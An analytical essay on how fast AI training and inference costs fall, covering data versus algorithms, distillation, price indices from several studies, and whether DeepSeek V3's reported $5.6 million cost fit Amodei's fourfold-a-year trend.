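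The experiment favours better data over model innovations on small models, but data may matter less on large ones, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it many times. Many of the best model innovations prevent training from failing, or memory from running out, as the model and the computer cluster grow, and don't save compute. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and expert-written data, so they tested only part of Millidge's argument.

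Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), separated the effect of better algorithms from that of better data by using a contest that holds the data fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. Including improvements made between GPT-2 and the start of the contest, Gundlach estimated that efficiency at fixed data and model size rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30-fold in total. Nearly all the savings during the contest came from doing fewer operations rather than from using the chips more efficiently.

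The speedrun rate is very close to the 1.58-fold a year that Gundlach's laboratory experiments imply for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a match Gundlach calls "suspiciously close". The match is weaker for 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, when the laboratory results imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Contestants may have found tricks that work only for that one model and loss target.

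Including data raises the total to roughly 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. However, Gundlach attributes much of the extra gain to using data better. GPT-2's developers trained it on a small dataset repeated many times, and a larger dataset used once would have helped even if the text were no better. Gundlach guesses that higher quality alone contributed only a two- to fourfold gain over the period, but accepts that data may explain most progress on specialised tests such as FrontierMath. Whether data or algorithms contribute more therefore depends on whether the researcher measures loss, everyday questions or expert problems.

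### How distillation lowers the compute needed

Distillation is the clearest case where data can replace training compute. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns at each position only which token came next. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model can supply its probabilities for every possible token, which gives the "student" model information about how plausible each alternative is. If the developer can see only the teacher's text, the student can train on the teacher's answers and worked reasoning instead. Either way, the training data is cleaner and more relevant than web text.

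An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT language model. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency.

Estimates of the compute saved by distillation usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a teacher and 3 × 10²³ FLOP on a student that performs almost as well. The student appears to be a 33-fold gain, but producing it took 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The saving is real for a rival that can get the teacher's outputs cheaply, and for a company that wants a small model to serve many customers, but not for a developer trying to advance the frontier.

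Researchers disagree about whether distillation can keep producing gains. One view is that it gives a single large improvement when developers first adopt it, after which small models advance only as fast as their teachers. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replies that better teachers keep producing gains. If a stronger teacher can raise a 40-billion-parameter student to the level that once required 100 billion parameters, the compute needed for that level falls again. These views are compatible if frontier models keep improving, but further reductions in compute for small models would then depend on continued spending on frontier models.

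Distillation is also not the whole explanation. The sixfold estimate from 2025 excluded models known to be distilled, though it may have included some others because developers don't always disclose distillation.

### Whether Amodei's figure counts gains twice

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects in detail to Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year. That rate would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, but Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models and knowing far less about it than Amodei.

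Byrnes suspects that part of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys many more chips, communication between them lowers this to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company could record a compute multiplier of 1.5. But an outsider who counts the new chips as extra compute has already assumed that they work as well as the old ones, so multiplying by 1.5 counts the engineers' work twice. The same happens if the company records a multiplier for adapting training to a new chip's faster, less precise arithmetic and a forecaster also counts the chip's higher speed.

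Public figures fit this account. In a reply to Byrnes, one reader listed the share of maximum speed that large training runs achieved: 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in several runs of 2024 and 2025. Engineers worked hard in those years, mostly to stop the share from falling as clusters grew. The reader offered the figures as evidence against an earlier draft of Byrnes's essay, which had allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from such work. Byrnes then revised the essay.

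Other replies challenged the low estimate for algorithms. Commenters listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which may give a 2x gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team answered that their paper's coverage stopped in 2023. Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5x to 10x.

Several readers also objected to the 16,000-fold calculation because Amodei gave fourfold a year as the current rate and thought progress had sped up. The 2020 figure he cited was only 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes replied that Amodei's description of regular small multipliers and occasional tenfold ones still implied at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. That inference is weak because Amodei did not say how often the tenfold ones occurred or whether they could all be combined. Some readers thought Amodei's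 multipliers included better data, which would make fourfold a year much easier to believe.

As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guessed at how this splits into factors, chosen to fit the total: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data. Removing the hardware factor leaves a 100-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year, for a small model on easy tests, where scale-dependent innovations help least.

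Byrnes identifies a real danger for forecasters but does not show that Amodei's number is wrong, because a figure based on dollars can properly include hardware gains.

### Projecting compute and efficiency together

The formula that multiplies training compute by an efficiency gain has a deeper problem when the gain depends on scale. With the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39, so it increases as developers scale up, even if nobody invents a better algorithm.

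| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in the Transformer's advantage | Yearly growth in LSTM-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7x | about 7x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| None | None | None |

Suppose a forecaster measures the 1.7-fold gain during years of fourfold compute growth and calls it software progress. Compute growth then slows to twofold. The forecaster treats the two trends as independent and predicts that effective compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, but it grows 2.6-fold. After five years the forecast is almost four times too high.

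The choice of reference algorithm matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if mixture-of-experts Transformers are trained with more compute each year and nothing else changes, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A scaling law fitted to Transformers already has a steeper slope than one fitted to LSTMs, so a forecaster who adds efficiency gains measured against LSTMs counts the same improvement twice.

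Measured progress is much slower when compute is held fixed. Using the first version of the experiments, Forethought calculated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months along the historical path of growing compute, but every 13 months for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought got the 13-month figure by spreading a 155-fold gain over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which makes the halving time about 18 months.

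These figures matter for proposals to limit the size of training runs. A fixed limit would soon become much less effective if efficiency tripled every year regardless of compute, but it would remain effective for longer if most gains need larger runs. It would also prevent some innovations from being recognized, because a method that looks ordinary in a small test may prove valuable only at a scale above the limit. Forethought points out that larger runs may allow kinds of innovation with no historical precedent, so past rates could underestimate future gains as well as overestimate them.

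The same issue affects forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software ever faster. Anson Ho thinks tenfold software progress makes such a feedback loop more plausible than the older threefold estimate did, because it suggests that research effort is highly productive. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research effort accounts for less of it. On balance, Ho now considers the loop less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

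Some efficiency gains do not depend on growing compute. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Forecasters should therefore assume that part of software progress will slow when compute growth slows and the rest will continue, though nobody has measured well enough how large each part is.

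Forecasting the compute needed to reach a fixed level of quality requires a different adjustment. At that level, the Transformer's saving over an LSTM is fixed and does not grow with the largest training runs. The compute needed will keep falling only if researchers find new methods, improve the data or distil from stronger teachers. Only distillation directly requires someone to keep training larger or better models, but it may be responsible for much of the fastest catching up by models trained with less compute.

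## How fast the price of a given performance falls

The fall in training compute only partly determines the price customers pay, because a developer spreads the cost of training over all its customers, while each answer requires additional inference compute. Suppose training costs $100 million, the model answers 20 billion questions, and each answer costs 2 cents to produce. Training then adds half a cent per question. Doubling the number of questions would halve the training cost per question but leave the 2 cents unchanged.

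The cost of training a model and the cost of running it can move in opposite directions. Extra training for a small model adds to the training cost but makes its answers cheaper. Reasoning training saves pretraining compute but makes answers longer, and therefore more expensive.

### Measuring the price of a fixed score

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of a question is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by their price, added together. A model with a higher token price can therefore cost less per question if it uses fewer tokens. Ignoring the input, a model that writes 10,000 tokens at $5 per million costs 5 cents a question, while a second model that charges twice as much per token but needs only 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents.

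Researchers measure the trend in price much as they do for training compute, by fitting a line to the record lows for a chosen score. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the expected cost of one correct solution, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. A model with a 20% success rate at 1 cent per attempt costs 5 cents per correct solution, while one with a 90% success rate at 3 cents per attempt costs 3.3 cents. The measure works only if the user can recognise a correct answer.

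### Estimates from 5-fold to 900-fold a year

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, an analysis of token prices on six benchmarks. The analysts used the scores of well-known models as milestones and tracked the cheapest model that reached each one. These models set successive price records for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
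|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for this milestone is 40-fold a year because it is based on a fitted line, which falls from $53 to 8 cents. The record-low price dropped 12-fold in one week, between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, then hardly moved from May to December. The milestone was low, since guessing on this four-option test would score 25%.

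The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The top figure matches the data for the price of equalling GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. That trend is based on only four models, and the annual rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same speed for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. In 2026 it added that the analysis did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained with the benchmarks in mind.

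Amodei gave the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said cost about a tenth as much to use as the original GPT-4. In the same Epoch AI data, the prices are $6.00 for Sonnet and $37.50 for GPT-4, so Sonnet cost about a sixth as much. Sonnet also scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, so its buyers received much of the improvement as higher quality instead of a lower price.

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments comparing Transformers with LSTMs, also worked on prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They recovered old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

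log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) + c × time

Here a, b and c are fitted constants, and c gives the yearly change in cost for models with equal scores. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

The price of a given performance on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 prices, and its interval included the possibility that the price did not fall. The team summarised the results as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. When they included models that were poor value, the three rates dropped to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

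Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, and a shorter account by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The new analysis measured the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell about 47% a quarter, which leaves 53% of the price at the end of each quarter. The yearly factor is therefore:

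1/(1 − 0.47)⁴ = 1/0.079 ≈ 13

Small differences in the quarterly rate compound into larger differences over a year. A price that falls 46% a quarter falls 11.8-fold in a year, and one that falls 48% a quarter falls 13.7-fold. The estimates varied by benchmark, from 39% a quarter on games (about 7-fold a year) to 52% on mathematics (about 19-fold).

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. They put the cost at 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall in just under 18 months. This example is far from typical, since a rate of 13-fold a year would have cut the cost about 47-fold over that period. They date o3 to January 2025, but Epoch AI's capability data lists its release as April 2025, which would make the fall even faster.

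### Why a constant rate misleads

The 13-fold figure averages over performance levels that were first reached at different times. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level falls about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the price falls about 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

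The table shows the price of a hypothetical task that costs $100 when AI can first do it. In the second column, the rate of decline slows evenly over two years and then stays at 32% a quarter. The other columns show forecasts that use a single rate throughout.

| Time since first reached | Slowing rate | Constant 47% | Constant 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 year | $2.67 | $7.89 | $1.34 |
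| 2 years | $0.29 | $0.62 | $0.02 |
| 3 years | $0.06 | $0.05 | $0.0002 |

Forecasting with the average rate gives a price that is almost three times too high after one year but close after three. Extending the early rate gives a price that is about 16 times too low after two years and about 250 times too low after three. For a performance level that is already two years old, the average rate of 13-fold a year overstates the next year's fall by a factor of 2.7.

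This pattern may explain much of Epoch AI's earlier range. A recently reached performance level has only a short price history, which covers the period of fastest decline. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores. Prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Higher scores have usually been reached more recently, so these differences do not show that price declines in general are speeding up.

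Prices also fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast that is right about the average decline over several years can therefore be badly wrong about the next six months.

### The cheapest model and the rest of the market

Studies that follow the cheapest model show what a buyer could pay by switching whenever a better offer appears. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the market more broadly, using 21,024 list prices and a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. Its hedonic index estimates how price varies with quality, then measures how the price of equal quality changes from month to month.

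From January 2025 to July 2026, quality-adjusted prices per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, so customers who stayed with the same model saved little. Nearly all the benefit came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. February and September 2025 accounted for half the total fall in quality-adjusted prices, which did not fall between January and July 2026.

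| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Lowest token price for a fixed score | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, for models offering good value | 5x to 10x |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13x |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted token prices across the market | 1.7x |

An index of the whole market includes many models that a buyer looking for the best value would ignore. A price per token also misses savings from shorter answers. But these differences may not explain the whole gap, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than the studies of the cheapest models suggest.

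The contrast is starkest for early 2026, when Zhu found no decline. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, tracks the lowest cost per task at a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That cost fell 56-fold, from $1.22 in February to 2.2 cents in August. The post also says that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much as a year earlier, so the 56-fold fall is another case of a short period giving an extreme rate.

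Zhu also found that six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale showed signs consistent with their questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the measured price decline by more than half under two of the three statistical methods. This problem affects any price adjusted with benchmark scores, because leaked questions can make a new, cheap model look closer in capability to an old, expensive one than it is.

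### What makes prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. The team took the decline in open-model prices as a measure of technical progress and attributed the extra decline among all models to competition. They then divided out an estimated 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computing. Their estimates imply this breakdown:

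| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice exam |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Other technical gains | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The middle row's estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, is a remainder that also includes better data and distillation. The competition factors are weak evidence, because the intervals for open models and for all models overlap heavily. The threefold figure also depends on selecting the open models that offered the best value. Among all open models on GPQA Diamond, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced.

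Hardware is the smallest technical factor and does not always help. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, so other gains must have more than offset the increase wherever the price of a given performance kept falling.

Smaller models account for part of the remainder. Distillation and better training let a small model match an older large one while doing fewer calculations per token. Epoch AI suspects this has a limit, because a model below some size may be unable to carry out varied, many-step tasks however well it is trained. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

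Better serving techniques make the same model cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Engineers can also compress the intermediate results a model stores for text it has already processed, or move them to cheaper memory. This frees memory so that each chip can serve more users.

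Prices might also fall because investors are covering part of the cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that AI companies make large losses and that the curve would be much flatter if prices included those losses. AI companies rarely disclose what it costs to serve a particular model, so outsiders cannot calculate the adjustment.

A subsidy can hold prices down for years, but it can keep them falling only if it keeps growing. A company that goes from charging 50% above cost to charging half of cost cuts its price threefold, while a price that falls 13-fold a year drops about 2,200-fold in three years. Open-model prices are further evidence against subsidy as the main cause of the decline, since a company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss. However, those hosts do not have to recover the cost of training, so their prices can still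 be below the full cost of the technology.

If financing ran out, prices could jump. A threefold increase would undo about five months of decline at 13-fold a year, or about eight months at 5-fold. That would badly hurt a business that depends on current prices, but would have much less effect on a five-year forecast.

### The cost of finished work

A more serious objection is that a benchmark answer is only part of a job. Mira, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that companies also pay for repeated attempts, supporting software, checks and a person who approves the result. Mira expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

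Suppose a job needs $10 of AI use and $20 of human checking. If the AI price falls 13-fold, the total cost drops by 31%, from $30 to $20.77. Another 13-fold fall takes it to $20.06, a saving of only 3%. Further large savings then depend on the model becoming reliable enough to need less checking, and a lower price for the same score does not ensure that.

Little direct evidence exists on this cost. Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish a decline. Zhu took token counts from a single round of measurements in mid-2026 and applied them to earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's record of the cheapest options. These limits made the test too weak to contradict the 13-fold figure. Even a successful test of this kind would have covered only an evaluation suite, without the people and software around it.

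The benchmark trend is a better guide for work that is easy to check and consists of many similar pieces. CatalystNeuro wanted to read about 10,000 scientific papers to find out which had reused certain datasets. In August 2026, reading them all cost a little over $100, compared with several thousand dollars in March for the same level of capability. At the old price, the company could have afforded only a sample.

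### Why spending keeps rising

That project also shows why lower prices can increase spending. If the price of an answer falls 13-fold and customers ask for 50 times as many, they spend almost four times as much. They may also move to better models, whose cost per task has been rising.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best model available on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This range is rough because each benchmark has only five to seven record-setting models. They use a hypothetical case to show how costs can rise while prices fall. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a further improvement requires 100 times as much of it, the best performance costs 10 times more. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on an early version of the ARC-AGI benchmark.

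Higher spending on running models accounts for much of the progress on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models improved only about half as fast when running costs were held constant. Holding costs constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. On the AIME practice exam, a model costing 10 cents could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

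Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency that help explain these opposite trends. The access effect lets more people obtain existing capabilities. The performance effect lets those with the most compute reach capabilities that nobody had before, because each unit of their compute now achieves more. Falling prices for a fixed score measure the access effect. The rising cost of the best results shows that leading developers and their richest customers use their savings, and additional money, to pursue new capabilities.

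Expensive capabilities can take years to become widely affordable. A task that costs $3,000 when AI first completes it must become 1,000 times cheaper before someone with $3 can afford it. That takes about two years and eight months if the price falls 13-fold a year, three years at 10-fold and more than four at 5-fold. By then the leaders will probably have moved on to harder tasks, so wider access to old capabilities need not narrow the gap in what different users can do. Many ordinary consumers can use the best models today, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that if frontier costs keep rising, the best models may become available mainly to people and organisations with large budgets.

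## Was DeepSeek's cheap model on trend?

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model whose weights anyone can download. It performed about as well as leading American models on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek said training it cost $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The loss of close to $600 billion in market value was the largest ever for an American company, according to NBC DFW. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses rely on Nvidia chips, each fell by at least 8.7%.

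Amodei replied that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. If he is right, V3 supports the forecasting argument's second conclusion, that forecasters should expect a much cheaper model of equal quality.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which American export rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. The cluster took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens and finished all 14.8 trillion in under two months. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour.

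| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries and the price of the chips. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $40 million to buy.

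The costs that DeepSeek's figure omits are large at every AI company. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) noted that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. Bank of America called DeepSeek's figure "misleading" because of what it left out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had listed the main exclusions beside the figure. The misleading step was to compare the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

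Turning V3 into R1 added little to the training cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated the compute for the main RL stage from the number of training steps, questions, attempts and tokens, and put the total cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. Epoch AI warned that it was guessing how many questions DeepSeek used at each step. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025). Both figures fit Amodei's view that reasoning training was still at the cheap end of its scaling curve.

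### How V3 saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 256 small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to eight of them, plus a separate expert that handles every token. As a result, only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any token. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute, although the resulting model would also have performed better.

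A mixture of experts works badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when choosing which experts receive a token. After every training step, it lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus does not affect how much each expert's output counts.

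Another technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes V3 cheaper to run. V3 compresses the intermediate results it stores for earlier text and reconstructs what it needs, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict an additional token beyond the next one, so that it learned more from each position in the text.

Much of the remaining saving came from engineering. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in V3's training, which in theory is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit arithmetic. These numbers have a narrow range, so one extreme value can reduce the precision of many others. DeepSeek limited this problem by scaling the numbers in small groups. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

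Sending tokens to experts on different chips took about as long as the calculations, so DeepSeek's engineers ran the two at the same time. Epoch AI estimated that the chips still ran at only about 23% of their maximum 8-bit speed. That equals about 46% of their maximum 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. The estimate suggests that DeepSeek did not understate V3's chip time. Epoch AI thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

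Several of these ideas predated December 2024. DeepSeek had introduced its compressed attention and tested its mixture-of-experts design in V2, about six months earlier. Epoch AI concluded that the company had gradually developed, over the course of 2024, most of what made R1 successful. This looks more like a series of moderate compute multipliers than a single breakthrough.

### Amodei's calculation

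Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay. If the cost of a given quality falls fourfold a year, a model equal to Sonnet should by then have cost about 3 to 4 times less:

4^(9/12) = 2.8

4^(12/12) = 4

Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than the American models "by ~2x on the scaling curve", meaning that an American developer could have matched V3 with about half the money it spent on its own better model. The two factors multiply to give 4 × 2 = 8, so by this reasoning V3 could cost an eighth as much as the American models without being ahead of the trend.

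Amodei said that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train it. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, so he could describe DeepSeek as "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The period Amodei used is slightly too long. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and he described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, a fourfold yearly fall in cost and the same factor of two imply a model 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper, rather than 8 times. That range still includes 5.4, so V3 looks close to the trend rather than behind it.

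### Changing the yearly rate

Amodei's rate was a guess, and later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year. The table shows Amodei's calculation with other rates, keeping his factor of two and his period of 9 to 12 months. The last column uses an assumed cost of $30 million for Sonnet.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving | Expected cost of V3 |
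|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4 to 4 times | $7.5 million to $8.9 million |
| 4-fold | 5.7 to 8 times | $3.8 million to $5.3 million |
| 10-fold | 11 to 20 times | $1.5 million to $2.7 million |
| 50-fold | 38 to 100 times | $0.3 million to $0.8 million |

Any cost DeepSeek reported between $300,000 and $8.9 million would have fit the trend at some rate in Ho's interval. A higher cost would not have refuted the trend either, since DeepSeek could have been less efficient than its rivals. The range is wider if the factor of two is wrong, or if the comparison allows for cheaper hardware, which Ho's interval does not cover.

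V3 is therefore only a weak test of the general claim that costs fall quickly, but it's a better test of Amodei's specific rate. If costs fall fourfold a year, V3 should have been eight times cheaper than Sonnet. A V3 that had cost $500,000 would have been 60 times cheaper than a $30 million Sonnet, far too large a saving to fit that rate.

The trend does rule out the claim Amodei was answering, that DeepSeek had achieved for $6 million what cost American companies billions. If the comparable American training run had cost even $1 billion, V3 would have been about 180 times cheaper, more than a 50-fold yearly rate predicts. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the American models cost, and less about the exact rate of progress.

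We can also work backwards from V3's cost to find the implied yearly fall in costs. With the more accurate gap of 7 to 10 months, the fall is 2.0-fold to 2.7-fold a year if Sonnet cost $20 million, 3.3-fold to 5.5-fold if it cost $30 million, and 6-fold to 13-fold if it cost $50 million. These rates are all within the range of existing estimates, but they vary too much to show which estimate is right.

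### Comparisons that put DeepSeek ahead of the trend

Comparing compute avoids the problem of undisclosed costs, because Meta published the details of its Llama 3 models. Epoch AI calculated that V3 used about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model. Meta released the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, five months before V3. A tenfold fall in five months is a rate of about 250-fold a year, five times the top of Anson Ho's interval.

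This extreme rate probably has more to do with Llama than with the speed of progress. Meta's model was already inefficient for its date because it did not use a mixture of experts or several of V3's other techniques. Epoch AI described V3 as an example of models becoming about three times cheaper to develop each year. The tenfold saving fits that trend only if most of it comes from Llama having been behind the best methods of the time.

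People who knew only the published models thus had good reason to be impressed by V3, while people at Anthropic or OpenAI who knew privately of cheaper training runs had less reason. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency.

R1's price was further from the trend than V3's training cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which it had announced four months earlier. o1 scored higher on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both models' results. Roodman and Bye later found that the price of a newly reached performance level fell 66% a quarter. At that rate, a price falls a little more than fourfold in four months, but o1's price per token was 27 times R1's.

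Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's large profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to the cost of running it. A forecast of technical efficiency would not have predicted such a price cut, which depended on a competitor releasing a similar model with a different pricing strategy.

A reader commenting on a copy of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised a different objection. Amodei called R1 much less interesting than V3 from an engineering perspective, but the reader thought this ignored R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained to reason by RL without first showing it worked examples. The reader asked whether the large laboratories already knew this would work. If they did, they had not published it, so the result was news to everyone else. A cost trend can't show whether the result should have been expected, because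 the discovery was about which training method would work.

### Undisclosed costs, hindsight and interest

Amodei's argument depends on Sonnet's cost, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. He put it at "a few $10M's" but declined to give the exact figure, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's cost. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was 3.6 times cheaper, which is a slower improvement than a fourfold yearly rate predicts. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper, which is slightly faster than that rate predicts.

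DeepSeek's figure is easier to check, but only partly. Amodei pointed out that outsiders could verify V3's size but not the number of tokens used to train it. Epoch AI found 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size. Epoch AI's estimate of chip speed also helps, because if DeepSeek had understated its chip-hours, the implied speed would have been implausibly high.

A more serious weakness is that Amodei did the calculation after he knew the answer. He chose the comparison models, the yearly rate and the factor of two, and changing any of them would have changed the result. With the 1.68-fold rate from 2020, which he cited but considered outdated, his method predicts a model only about 3 times cheaper, which would put V3 well ahead of the trend.

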